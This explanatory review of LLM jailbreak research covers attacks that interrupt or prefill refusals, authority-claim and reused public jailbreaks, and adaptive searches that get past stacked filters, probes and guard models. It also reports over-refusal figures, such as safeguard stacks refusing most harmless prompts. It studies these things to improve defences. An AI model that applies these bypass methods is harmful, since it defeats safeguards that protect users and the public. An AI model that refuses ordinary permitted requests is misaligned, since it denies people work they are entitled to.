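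### Interrupting a refusal halfway

If models tend to continue whatever they have started, a harmful passage inserted at any point in an answer should be able to redirect it. Lyu and colleagues tested this by cutting off a refusal at a random position and adding the start of a harmful answer. Llama-2-7B-Chat and Google's Gemma 2 continued with harmful content more than 75% of the time.

They then gave Llama-2-7B-Chat three kinds of extra training on the same safety examples. The first used plain refusals. The second taught the model to recover from the first 50 tokens of a harmful answer. The third interrupted each refusal with a harmful passage and trained the model to return to the refusal. To place the interruption, they tried 32 random points in the refusal and chose the one after which the current model was most likely to produce a harmful continuation. The table shows the share of requests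 that led to a harmful answer, for harmful passages of 25 and 100 tokens.

| Extra training | At the start, 25 | At the start, 100 | Inside a refusal, 25 | Inside a refusal, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain refusals | 75.3% | 84.3% | 76.6% | 85.8% |
| Recovery from the start | 3.8% | 20.9% | 18.4% | 34.3% |
| Recovery from the worst interruption | 6.5% | 21.2% | 2.7% | 5.9% |

The first row is a useful control for the earlier experiment by Qi and colleagues. Adding more refusals alone left the model highly vulnerable to attack, so the harmful openings in the training data must account for most of the improvement.

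Training the model to recover from harmful openings only partly protected it against interruptions inside a refusal. Training on interruptions carried over better, protecting the model against harmful openings almost as well as training on those openings did. Each kind of recovery training still worked best against the attack it resembled, just as training on one kind of prompt works best against similar prompts.

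The model trained on interruptions was also more resistant to ordinary attacks. On 200 harmful requests, an automated search for token strings succeeded on 2.5%, down from 34.5% for the original Llama-2-7B-Chat. The comparison doesn't include a model trained on plain refusals, so some of the gain could come from the additional safety training rather than the interruptions.

### Does the opening decide the rest?

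Measurements of divergence show where two models differ, but they don't show that the difference causes refusals. Qi and colleagues point out that divergence from the base model doesn't even show whether a model has become safer or more dangerous. Stronger evidence comes from experiments that change one part of the process and keep the rest the same.

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers to see what changed first as its safety training was removed. After six weight updates, the share of test requests that got a harmful answer had risen from 1.5% to 87.9%. The training signal was strongest for the first few tokens of each answer, and the model's predictions for those tokens changed most.

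They then repeated the fine-tuning with a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions, strong for the first five tokens and weak after that. With the penalty, Llama's rate of harmful answers rose to only 4.6%, compared with 88.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. For Gemma, the figures were 1.9% and 81.6%. The penalty made Llama somewhat worse at learning a harmless task, school mathematics, where its accuracy after fine-tuning was 37.4% instead of 41.7%. Gemma showed no such loss.

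Protecting the first tokens was enough to preserve refusal on direct requests, which is good evidence that those tokens cause much of it. The penalty does not make the rest of the answer safer.

Bach and colleagues intervened on the rest of the answer instead. While a Llama 3.1 chat model was writing, they compared its scores with those of the base model at every token. For each token that the base model favoured more, they changed the chat model's score to

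new score = chat score − α · (base score − chat score)

which pushes the chat model further from the base model in the direction it has already moved. With four tokens of a harmful answer supplied, the share of harmful answers fell from 47.5% to 0.2%. Most general benchmarks changed by less than two points.

Changing the predictions after the opening can therefore stop a harmful answer, but the method is imprecise. It raised the divergence from the base model from about 1.8 to 10 at the start of the answer, and from about 0.5 to 6 later on. It mostly suppressed punctuation, formatting and common words. The result shows that the later predictions matter, but not that they had changed so little because of weak training signals.

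*ShallowDefend* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that deliberately uses the opening of the model's output to influence the rest. The model first writes a short assessment of the user's intent, then a decision to comply or refuse, and then its reply. Reinforcement learning rewards the right decision on the last turn of a conversation. When the researchers forced the decision to be "refuse", the reply was safe in every case, even in models that had not had this training, so the decision does influence the reply.

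Training an early decision greatly improved safety in conversations where an attacker spreads a request over several turns, but it also increased over-refusal:

| Model | Safe replies, average of five attack tests | Harmless requests refused (XSB) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 59.9% | 30.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 90.4% | 54.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 46.1% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 93.4% | 56.8% |

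When the opening of an answer determines the rest, a model that mistakes a harmless request for a harmful one refuses the whole request.

### Safe and unsafe inputs inside the network

A model processes the prompt through many layers before it writes its first token. Each layer produces numbers called activations, and researchers can compare these across prompts to see which prompts the network represents similarly.

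Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, studied what safety training changes inside a model, mostly using small models and an artificial language. Each prompt combined an operation with something to perform it on. The combination determined whether the prompt counted as unsafe, just as designing a bicycle is harmless but designing a bomb is not. The models first learned the language, then learned to follow instructions in it, and finally learned to answer unsafe prompts with a special token that stood for a refusal.

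For each prompt, the researchers calculated

τ = distance to the average unsafe activation − distance to the average safe activation

A positive τ means that the network represents the prompt more like a safe one. Safety training separated safe prompts from unsafe ones, especially in the deeper layers, and the methods that gave better protection separated them further. The chat versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 also separated 500 safe and unsafe instructions in English. These chat models were compared with base models, so instruction tuning may have contributed.

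Jain and colleagues subtracted the model's weights before safety training from its weights afterwards and examined how the difference, ΔW, affected each prompt. It strongly affected unsafe prompts and had almost no effect on safe ones. It also barely affected successful attacks, whose activations resembled those of safe prompts. The types of attack that worked more often had activations closer to those of safe prompts.

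The artificial language let the researchers build attacks to match a particular explanation. For attacks based on mismatched generalisation, they gave an operation a second name that never appeared in safety training. The model could still carry out the operation under that name, and these attacks also produced activations much like those of safe prompts.

To test whether ΔW causes refusals, the researchers added different amounts of it to the weights from before safety training:

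new weights = old weights + α · ΔW

The weight change from safety training can be multiplied by a factor α and added to the helpful model's weights, so that α = 0 gives the helpful model and α = 1 gives the safety-trained one. Increasing α changed the model's behaviour mainly on unsafe prompts. Raising α above 1 made a model trained on demonstrations more resistant to jailbreaks, with no loss of performance on safe prompts. These results are causal evidence that the weight change produces the refusals.

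The evidence that attacks succeed by resembling safe prompts is only correlational. Jain and colleagues looked at attacks that had already worked, but did not test whether moving an attack's activations back towards the unsafe group would make the model refuse. Harmful requests can also get through without resembling safe prompts. In Aziz and colleagues' tests with rare languages, the models often failed to refuse harmful prompts even though their activations still separated harmful from harmless prompts fairly well.

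### Attacks that activate unusual features

Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, looked inside Llama 3.1 8B with a sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network that breaks activations down into simpler parts. It describes each set of activations as a combination of a few features from a long list, and many of these features correspond to concepts that people can recognise. Here the list had 65,536 features for activations made up of 4,096 numbers. If *x* is the original set of activations, x̂ is the reconstruction and zᵢ is the strength of feature *i*, training minimises

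‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ zᵢ

The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction, and the second keeps the features few and weak.

Suresh and colleagues proposed that an unfamiliar input should need more features to describe it. They first tested this on a small model trained only on children's stories without typing errors. When they put an error in every word, the number of active features rose by nearly 30%. Since they added the errors themselves, they could be sure that the unfamiliar text caused the increase.

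The researchers then ran 9,938 adversarial prompts from WildJailbreak on Llama 3.1 8B and compared the prompts that worked with those that failed. Of the 100 features most strongly correlated with success, an average of 10.2 were active at the end of a successful prompt and 5.3 at the end of an unsuccessful one. Some of this gap comes from choosing features for their correlation with success, but successful prompts also activated more features overall.

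This could be consistent with the finding that successful attacks look like safe prompts, because Suresh and colleagues compared successful attacks only with failed ones, not with harmless prompts. An attack could lack the pattern that normally triggers a refusal and still contain a lot of unusual material.

To reduce harmful answers, the researchers fine-tuned the model on about 8,000 of the prompts, using a pattern of features as the target instead of a written refusal. Training adjusted the layers before layer 19 so that, at the last token of a successful attack, the features at layer 19 moved towards their average strengths for attacks the model had refused. On 1,988 held-out prompts, the share that got a harmful answer fell from 46% to 7%.

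The model's accuracy on a broad knowledge test dropped by only 0.09 points, and its over-refusal rate on OR-Bench fell from 3.5% to 3.0%. The over-refusal rate isn't directly comparable with the result of Gupta and colleagues, whose training on WildJailbreak attacks made a Llama model of the same size refuse most harmless prompts that used the same disguises as the attacks. OR-Bench mainly tests harmless requests on subjects that sound dangerous, so a model that had learned to refuse anything in the style of a jailbreak could still do well on it.

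The held-out prompts came from the same dataset as the training prompts, so the 7% applies to familiar kinds of attack. The fine-tuning stopped 90.39% of the attacks that had worked before, which would leave about 4.4% of all prompts still working. The other two or three percentage points must be prompts that failed before the fine-tuning and worked after it, perhaps only because of randomness in the answers or the judging.

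The experiment shows that changing the activations partway through the network can turn compliance into refusal, but it does not show that the extra features made the attacks work. The average activations for refused attacks have fewer unusual features, but they presumably also contain whatever causes the later layers to produce a refusal, and the fine-tuning moved the model towards both at once. Switching off only the extra features during a successful attack would show which of the two matters.

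## How the gaps appear under new attacks

Suresh and colleagues cut harmful answers to 7%, but they measured this on prompts from the same dataset as their training examples. Attackers can use prompts unlike those in the dataset. They can reword a request, as Andriushchenko and Flammarion did by changing its tense, or put it in another language or encoding. They can also place it inside a long document, which a model trained mostly on prompts a few sentences long has had little practice refusing. They can split a harmful request across several messages in a conversation, each of which looks harmless. When a model uses tools, the instruction may come from a web page or an email, and the model may cause harm through an action rather than an answer.

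A model can resist one of these changes and still fail on another, so developers test each one separately. Anthropic's June 2026 system card has separate sections on single requests, multi-turn conversations, agents, and attackers who adapt to the defence. Attackers can also combine changes, as Shida and colleagues did with gpt-oss-20b, and no test can include every combination.

### Fixed and adaptive tests

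In a fixed test, every model gets the same list of adversarial prompts. This makes models easy to compare and shows whether old attacks still work. An adaptive attacker instead changes the prompt based on the system's response and tries again.

Fixed tests tend to overstate how well a model would resist an attacker who can try new attacks. A benchmark score is usually an average over the attacks on a list, while an attacker only needs the one that works best. Many lists are also public, and training a model on those attacks or similar ones raises its score even if the model is no harder to attack in other ways.

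In both kinds of test, more tries make an attacker more likely to succeed at least once, even if they keep sending the same prompt. An adaptive attacker can do better by using each failure to improve the next prompt.

A test in which every attack fails is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many attacks there were. If the true success rate is 3/*n*, the chance that *n* independent tries all fail is

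(1 − 3/n)ⁿ ≈ e⁻³ ≈ 5%

A run of 300 failed attacks is still compatible with a success rate of 1%. At that rate, an attacker who tried another 300 times would have about a 95% chance of getting through at least once.

### Safeguards around the model

Besides safety training, which changes the model's weights, companies often add external filters that leave the weights unchanged. Anthropic, for example, runs its Fable 5 model with classifiers, separate AI systems that detect potential misuse and stop the main model from responding. These filters can also have gaps, which may differ from the gaps in the model's training.

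Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model that is easy to jailbreak:

- a likelihood filter, which blocks text that the model finds very improbable, such as a string of random tokens
- a token-anomaly check, which looks for odd text without using a model
- two probes, simple classifiers that read the model's activations at a middle layer and at an early one
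- a system prompt that encourages refusal
- a perturbation vote, which sends four copies of the prompt with some characters changed and gives an answer in line with the majority
- a guard model, a separate network with 8 billion weights that classifies prompts and answers as safe or unsafe.

The test used 100 harmful requests and four attacks on each safeguard. Two attacks were fixed. One was the plain request, and the other added a single string of tokens, prepared in advance, to the end of the request. The other two attacks adapted to the safeguard. The "sentence search" combined ready-made framing sentences with the request and tried about 720 candidates per request. In the "rewriting attack", a language model read the target's replies and reworded its own prompt, using only about 24 candidates per request.

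The table shows the share of 300 attempts, three for each request, that got a harmful answer.

| Safeguard | Plain request | Fixed string | Sentence search | Rewriting attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 32% | 74% | 22% |
| Likelihood filter | 7% | 0% | 72% | 24% |
| Token-anomaly check | 7% | 32% | 74% | 24% |
| Middle-layer probe | 3% | 29% | 73% | 21% |
| Early-layer probe | 3% | 32% | 75% | 21% |
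| System prompt | 3% | 13% | 75% | 7% |
| Perturbation vote | 3% | 5% | 65% | 19% |
| Guard model | 0% | 0% | 3% | 19% |

The likelihood filter blocked every prompt that contained the fixed string but none from the sentence search, whose prompts always read like normal text. It would have looked like a perfect defence on a benchmark of such strings. The middle-layer probe blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful requests, but it also blocked nothing from the sentence search.

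The best safeguard depended on the attack. Against the sentence search, only the guard model helped much, and the system prompt made no difference. Against the rewriting attack, the system prompt worked best. The guard model let through 19% of the rewriting attempts, compared with 22% when there was no safeguard, so it accounts for little of the roughly 81% failure rate that Alotaibi and Ahmed cite in its favour. The comparison is slightly unfair to the guard model, because searches against a safeguard started from prompts that the researchers had already optimised against the unprotected model.

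The rewriting attack tried a thirtieth as many candidates as the sentence search, which probably explains why it did worse against the other safeguards. It did better against the guard model, and the researchers think this is because the framing sentences revealed the jailbreak, whereas the rewritten requests looked harmless. The automatic grading was noisy, so differences of a few points in the table mean little, but the gap between 3% and 19% is well outside sampling error.

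### Why stacked safeguards disappoint

Developers combine safeguards in the hope that one will catch what another misses. If two safeguards let through shares p₁ and p₂ of the same prompts, the share that gets past both is

p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their failures. Two filters that each let through 10% would together let through 1% if their failures were unrelated, but 6.4% if ρ were 0.6.

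A real stack is more complicated, because some safeguards change the text that the next one receives, and an attacker can optimise against the whole stack. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested the six safeguards other than the guard model. When they attacked each one separately, 47% of attempts got past all six. When they attacked the six together, 57% did. A developer who tested the safeguards only separately would have overestimated the system's safety.

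The full stack of seven let through 2%, about the same as the guard model alone. It also refused 83% of the harmless prompts in one test and 99.5% in another, compared with 8% and 16% for Vicuna without safeguards. Of the 100 harmless prompts in the first test, the stack refused 23 that no single safeguard had refused. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, none of the 300 attacks on the full stack succeeded, but the stack also refused every harmless prompt.

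These results for the stack come from the sentence search. The rewriting attack might well have done better than this search, since the low rate on Vicuna depends almost entirely on the guard model. Both target models date from 2023, and the study covers only single-message attacks.

### Same training, different weaknesses

The 150 small models that Chang and colleagues trained had no external filters, so their failures show the limits of trained refusal alone. Models from the same pretraining run broke on nearly the same jailbreak prompts (a correlation of 0.984), while models from separate runs on the same text overlapped less (0.811).

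Of the prompts that got past one model's refusals at least nine times in ten, 75% were just as reliable on another model from the same pretraining run, but only 61% were on a model from a separate run with the same text. Only 0.5% of the prompts were this reliable across all 75 pretraining runs, with one model tested from each. For two models from separate runs on the same text, only about 0.2% of prompts worked at least nine times in ten on one and at most one time in ten on the other.

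An old list of jailbreaks is a decent guide to how a new model will do on average. The 10% of prompts that worked best on one model worked only about 7% less often on a model from a separate run. The list is much less useful for finding the new model's worst weakness. When one template beat another by 10 to 20 percentage points, their order reversed on a separate run 25% of the time, compared with 2% for a copy of the same run.

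Repeating the pretraining exactly does not solve this. Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice with the same starting weights and order of text. The resulting models correlated with the original at only about 0.84, and with each other at 0.85. Graphics processors don't always do their arithmetic in the same order, and these tiny differences were apparently enough to change the result of training.

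Even after the same safety training, separate runs can differ in how strongly a given prompt triggers the model's internal signal for refusal, and this explains part of the difference in their weaknesses. Researchers can find a direction in a model's activations that is linked to refusing, and pushing the activations along it makes the model refuse more often. Chang and colleagues measured how far each prompt lay along this direction in one model, then imposed those values, one per prompt, on a model from a separate run. This moved the second model's pattern of weaknesses about halfway towards the first model's, on a scale where a full match is the similarity between two copies of one run. The match got worse when they assigned the values to the wrong prompts.

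### What happened when the safety data changed

All of these comparisons used the same safety data. In a further experiment, Chang and colleagues replaced Tülu 3's safety examples with 110,800 examples from other public datasets. The new set had the same number of refusals of harmful prompts, and the rest of the training was unchanged. The table shows how closely pairs of models matched in which jailbreaks worked on them, separately for the two sources of test prompts. All the models were pretrained on the same text.

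| Pair of models | WildJailbreak (2,000 prompts) | HarmBench jailbreaks (1,212 prompts) |
|---|---|---|
| Same run, both with Tülu 3 safety data | 0.987 | 0.983 |
| Separate runs, both with Tülu 3 safety data | 0.854 | 0.773 |
| Same run, different safety data | 0.390 | 0.821 |
| Separate runs, different safety data | 0.339 | 0.684 |

On the HarmBench jailbreaks, changing the safety data altered the pattern of weaknesses slightly less than changing the pretraining run did. On WildJailbreak prompts it altered the pattern far more, and the correlation fell to 0.390. Overall, changing the safety data had the larger effect, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. They therefore limit their claim about the importance of pretraining to models with the same safety training.

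The contrast probably arises because Tülu 3's safety data contains about 50,000 WildJailbreak examples, which the swap removed. If so, safety examples mainly affect how a model responds to similar prompts and have much less effect on whether other jailbreaks work.

The evidence has some weak points. The researchers chose to split the results by source only after seeing the data, and they tried just one replacement dataset on three base models. The HarmBench prompts also reuse the same 91 templates, some much stronger than others, so the results for any two models on these prompts will tend to be similar.

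The experiment also does not show that matching examples make a model safer. Chang and colleagues expected the models to become more vulnerable after the swap, but the share of answers that the automatic judge did not count as refusals fell from 49% to 25%. Much of this fall may come from the judge's errors, because hand checks showed that it missed many refusals, probably more in the original models. A rough correction gives a fall from about 26% to 21%, but the hand-checked samples are too small to be sure of even that. Still, there is no sign that removing the WildJailbreak examples made the models more vulnerable overall.

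### When a known attack still works

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model from China, is a much simpler example of a gap. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, tested it for FAR.AI through DeepSeek's official service. The model refused every direct request for help with cyberattacks, terrorism, or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But each of three attacks got harmful answers to at least 98% of requests in every area. The jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

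One of the attacks was a prompt that someone had posted on social media to jailbreak the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2. It worked unchanged on 100% of requests and took about 15 minutes of effort. The other two attacks succeeded on 99.6% of requests and took 45 and 150 minutes. One claimed special authority for the user, and the other supplied the start of the model's answer, as in FAR.AI's test of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

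The reused prompt was already public, so we can learn little from it about how hard new attacks are to anticipate. Either DeepSeek did not train the new model against it, or the training failed. A fixed test that included this prompt would have revealed the problem before release.

Other fixed tests might have missed it. Ubicloud, a cloud company, gave DeepSeek-V4-Pro a jailbreak score of 93.5 out of 100 on attacks from JailbreakBench, a published benchmark. The two tests used different requests and judging methods, so their numbers aren't directly comparable. But a buyer who saw only the benchmark score could easily have concluded that the model was hard to jailbreak.

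### Tests of whole products

Commercial products usually combine trained refusal with external filters. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. In the earlier Fable 5, the cybersecurity classifiers passed requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. As a result, Anthropic found that Fable 5 did about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests, although its underlying model was far more capable. Failing to get help with a cyberattack from such a product is therefore little evidence that the model itself would have refused.

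The broadest evidence on deployed systems comes from the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. The institute tested leading companies' systems for universal jailbreaks, attacks that work across a range of harmful requests, and found one for every system it tested. The jailbroken systems' answers were almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

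The institute tested two models released six months apart, measuring how long an expert took to find a universal jailbreak for requests about biological misuse. Jailbreaking the first took 10 minutes with a weakness that was already public, while the second took more than 7 hours and required a new attack.

This progress followed several changes at once, including new kinds of safety training, real-time monitoring and faster repair of known jailbreaks, so the UK AI Security Institute's figures do not separate out the effect of trained refusal. The institute also warns that a small monitoring model may not understand a language or encoding that the main model can use, which would leave a gap in the monitoring.

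Progress was also uneven. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the institute's findings, Davies (2025) contrasted jailbreaks that took 5 hours for biological misuse with ones that took 10 minutes for other harmful content. Within a single category, the institute's testers sometimes got answers to harmful requests just by asking. More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. In data from a public competition, capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks (R² = 0.097).

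Davies reports that open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can switch off its filters, leaving only its refusal training, which cheap methods can also remove. The comparison therefore does not isolate the effect of filters.

The UK AI Security Institute's report covers models released up to October 2025. In February 2026, the institute introduced an automated method for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so the hours experts need to jailbreak a system may no longer be a good measure of its safety.

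FAR.AI measured cost instead of time in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Its software split known jailbreak techniques into parts, recombined the parts, and sent several hundred thousand prompts to four products. An attack counted as universal if it succeeded on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as cybersecurity.

| Product | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
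|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all areas, $24 for cybersecurity alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found, probably over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found, probably over $14,000 |

Every weakness FAR.AI found was to a known type of attack that already had a defence. As with DeepSeek, the failures that took the least effort to produce came from attacks the developers could have prepared for. The estimates for the two strongest products apply only to this attack software, which used a limited set of techniques and modelled a low-effort attacker. For some models, an expert who could learn from earlier results found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

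Developers can close a particular gap quickly by adding a filter. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a new classifier for Fable 5 blocks, "in over 99% of cases", a jailbreak technique that had prompted US export controls. That figure is for a technique that was already known when the company built the classifier. Similarly, the likelihood filter around Vicuna caught 100% of the attacks that used the string of tokens, but none of those from the sentence search.

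## Training on generated and evolving attacks

A filter built to catch one known jailbreak does little to stop the next one, so developers also try to train models on a wider, changing set of attacks. They can add new attacks between training runs, alter the network's internal representations of prompts, generate new wordings, or train an attacker alongside the model.

### Adding new attacks between runs

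The simplest approach is to keep searching for attacks and use the ones found to improve the next model. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes this cycle for the company's browser agent. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to automate the search for ways to hijack the agent, and patched what it found. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours, about 80 years on a single chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. When someone reports a jailbreak, the company reproduces it, works on a fix and tests again.

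Old attacks remain useful as tests. OpenAI checked its newer GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and ran new rounds of red teaming with its latest attack models. OpenAI reports that Astra is significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, but the company also changed its training techniques, so the result doesn't show how much the growing collection of attacks contributed.

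Even a collection that grows between releases stays fixed during each training run.

### Shifting prompts inside the network

Developers can also search for attacks during training. Searching over text is slow because a program has to try one replacement token after another. A prompt's embeddings are easier to search because they are numbers, so software can change them by tiny amounts and calculate which change makes a harmful answer more likely. Hu and colleagues cite earlier work in which searching over embeddings made adversarial training orders of magnitude more efficient than searching over text.

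Each training example has a harmful prompt *x*, a harmful answer yₕ and a refusal yᵣ. Write δ for the shift in the prompt's embeddings and π for the model's probabilities. The loss is

L(x, δ) = log π(yₕ|x + δ) − log π(yᵣ|x + δ)

This is the natural logarithm of the harmful answer's probability divided by the refusal's. It is 0 when the two are equally likely and −6 when the refusal is about 400 times more likely.

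Training alternates between changing the shift δ to raise the loss and changing the model's weights to lower it, as Mądry and colleagues did for images. When the same prompt comes up again, the search for δ starts over against the updated model and may find a different shift.

A shifted embedding may not match any real token, so the model trains on inputs that nobody could type. This still helped against real text when Hu and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B this way. The success rate of an automated search for token strings fell from 39% of requests to 4%, although the training prompts contained no such strings. But every shift starts from a prompt in the training set, so the same model still failed against most newly generated, natural-sounding prompts.

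### Generating new wordings

To cover more of those prompts, Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT) generates new ones before the embedding search begins.

An ordinary language model predicts an answer from a prompt. DAT needs the reverse, which is to start from a harmful answer and find prompts that could have led to it. Diffusion language models can do this because they learn to fill in missing text anywhere in a passage, including before text that is already there. Hu and colleagues supplied a compliant harmful answer and had a diffusion model called LLaDA fill in the prompt. They generated 1,000 prompts for each of 100 harmful behaviours, tried them on the model they wanted to protect, and kept the 16 per behaviour that worked best. Training on these 1,600 prompts then minimises

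E[max L(x, δ)] + λ · KL(π₀ ‖ π)

The maximum is over the shifts δ, and the average is over the harmful answers and the prompts generated for them. The second term is a KL penalty measured on ordinary conversations and weighted by λ.

The paper includes a theorem about when generated prompts are a good substitute for real ones. Let R(q) be the average worst-case loss over the real prompts that go with harmful answers, and R(g) the same average over generated prompts. For a single harmful answer *y*, the two differ by

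Σ (q(x|y) − g(x|y)) · loss(x)

where the sum runs over all prompts. If the loss never exceeds *M* in size, this is at most M · Σ |q(x|y) − g(x|y)|. Half of that last sum is the total variation distance, which is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no prompts in common. Let ε be an upper limit on its average over all harmful answers. Then

|R(q) − R(g)| ≤ 2Mε

With a loss of 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, *M* is 1. If ε were 0.05, the failure rate on real prompts could be at most 10 percentage points higher than on generated ones.

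The theorem assumes, without justification, that ε is small. At ε = 1 the bound is 2M, which is trivial because two averages between −M and M can never differ by more than that. The distance between two distributions over whole prompts can easily be close to 1, since there are so many ways to phrase a request. Hu and colleagues also keep only the most effective 16 of every 1,000 prompts, so the model trains on a different distribution from the one in the theorem. Finally, R(q) is an average, so it can hide failures on rare prompts.

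The case for DAT therefore depends on the experiments. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B on 100 harmful requests. The last column gives the model's compliance with harmless prompts from XSTest, a test for over-refusal.

| Extra training | Requests broken by any of five attacks | Requests broken by generated prompts | XSTest compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 98% | 0.660 |
| Embedding shifts on fixed prompts | 88% | 88% | 0.464 |
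| Latent adversarial training | 94% | 94% | 0.444 |
| Circuit breakers | 94% | 92% | 0.672 |
| MixAT | 77% | 77% | 0.456 |
| DAT | 36% | 32% | 0.464 |

Latent adversarial training shifts activations deeper in the network rather than shifting the embeddings. Circuit breakers redirect the internal activations behind harmful answers, and MixAT combines embedding shifts with attacks in real text. The circuit-breaker training data included XSTest, so the method's compliance score on that test isn't comparable with the others.

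An attacker with all five methods succeeded on 36% of requests after DAT, compared with 77–94% after the earlier defences. On Qwen2.5-14B, the success rate was 18% after DAT, compared with 75% and 93% after the two other defences tested.

Nearly all of this advantage comes from one attack, the generated prompts in the third column, which were made with the same diffusion technique as DAT's training data. The other four attacks each succeeded on at most 8% of requests after DAT. Adding their success rates gives an upper bound of 18% for the four together, compared with 10% after MixAT. An evaluation without the diffusion attack might well have ranked MixAT first. The diffusion attack still deserves some weight, because its prompts transferred between models much better than those of two rival attacks. But Hu and colleagues present their method as a response to past-tense rewording and translation,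 and neither is among the five attacks.

DAT also made the models refuse more. On Llama, XSTest compliance fell from 0.660 to 0.464, the same level as after embedding shifts on fixed prompts. Most of this drop therefore seems to come from the embedding shifts, and the generated prompts added protection without lowering compliance further. On Qwen, however, compliance fell from 0.748 to 0.544 after embedding shifts alone, and further to 0.464 after DAT. When Hu and colleagues tuned DAT on Llama to keep compliance close to the original level, it was only about as robust as earlier adversarial training.

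### Which generated prompts help

More wordings improved robustness. When Hu and colleagues raised the number of generated prompts per behaviour from 1 to 16, the success rate of the diffusion attack fell from 54% to 22%. Compliance stayed at around 0.4, slightly lower than in the main experiment, which may be why the 22% is lower than the 32% in the table.

The quality of the prompts also mattered. In another run, the researchers trained a model on the 16 least effective of the 1,000 generated prompts. It resisted the attack on only 39% of requests, compared with 78% for a model trained on the 16 most effective prompts. Even training on one effective prompt per behaviour worked better than training on the 16 weakest, with 46% of requests resisted. Adding prompts to a dataset may therefore achieve little if the model already handles them.

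DAT also has this limitation. Hu and colleagues chose the prompts that worked best on the model before training. As the model learns, some of these prompts stop working, and discarded ones may start to. The embedding shifts adapt to the changing model, but the 1,600 prompts stay the same.

### Training an attacker alongside the model

Self-play keeps generating prompts as the model changes. One model attacks, another defends, and both learn from the result. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, use a single language model for both roles. Their method, Self-RedTeam, repeats these steps:

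1. The software draws a plain request from a set of 26,000, half of them harmful and half harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.
2. The model plays the attacker and rewrites the request. It disguises a harmful request, or makes a harmless one look suspicious.
3. The same model plays the defender and answers the rewritten prompt. It cannot see the attacker's reasoning.
4. A separate judge model labels whether the prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful and whether the answer is a refusal.
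5. The defender earns reward for safe answers, for refusing harmful prompts and for answering harmless ones. The attacker earns reward when the defender gets these wrong, and for preserving the intent of the original request.
6. Reinforcement learning updates the weights, and the next round begins with a changed attacker and a changed defender.

Without the harmless requests, a defender could win every round by refusing everything.

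Liu and colleagues also prove a safety guarantee for an idealised version of the game. Suppose the judge scores a plain refusal as 0, a harmful answer below 0 and a safe, useful answer above 0. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy. The defender could refuse every prompt and score 0, so its average score at equilibrium must be at least 0. The attacker could switch to sending any one prompt every time, but this cannot help it, so the defender's average score on that prompt must also be at least 0. This is true of every prompt, so the defender answers all of them safely.

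The guarantee has several weaknesses. It applies to the judge's score for an answer, which may be wrong. If the defender's answers vary, an average score above 0 still allows an occasional harmful one. The proof also assumes an attacker that can send any prompt, while the real attacker rewrites requests from a fixed set. Nothing shows that training reaches an equilibrium, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that reaching one exactly is hard.

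### Self-play against training on fixed attacks

To test whether a changing attacker helps, Liu and colleagues also trained a defender with reinforcement learning on a fixed set of attacks. Both defenders started from Qwen2.5-14B and received the same extra training on ordinary conversations. The first four rows of the table give the share of attacks that got a harmful answer.

| Test | Original model | Fixed attacks | Self-play |
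|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
| WildGuard test | 16.9% | 12.2% | 8.0% |
| HarmBench | 13.1% | 8.4% | 6.4% |
| DAN jailbreaks | 21.7% | 10.4% | 10.6% |
| Disguised harmless requests answered | 99.2% | 98.8% | 96.9% |

Self-play improved on training with fixed attacks by an average of 17.33% (relative) across 11 safety tests. The largest absolute gain was on WildJailbreak, the dataset that also supplied the plain requests for training. Self-play made no difference on the DAN jailbreaks. The model also became slightly more likely to refuse disguised harmless requests.

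Self-play compares well with latent adversarial training on over-refusal. Liu and colleagues report that latent adversarial training nearly eliminated harmful answers from Llama 3.1 8B, but XSTest compliance fell from 0.924 to 0.004. After self-play, compliance was about 0.95. Hu and colleagues saw a much smaller drop with latent adversarial training on Llama 3, so the size of the drop probably depends on how the method is tuned.

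Self-play did far less against attacks that span several turns. It reduced the success rate of X-Teaming, an automated attacker that plans a whole conversation, from 76–88% to 62–80%, depending on the size of the Qwen model. The attacker in Self-RedTeam writes only one message, so the defender never trains on attacks that build up gradually.

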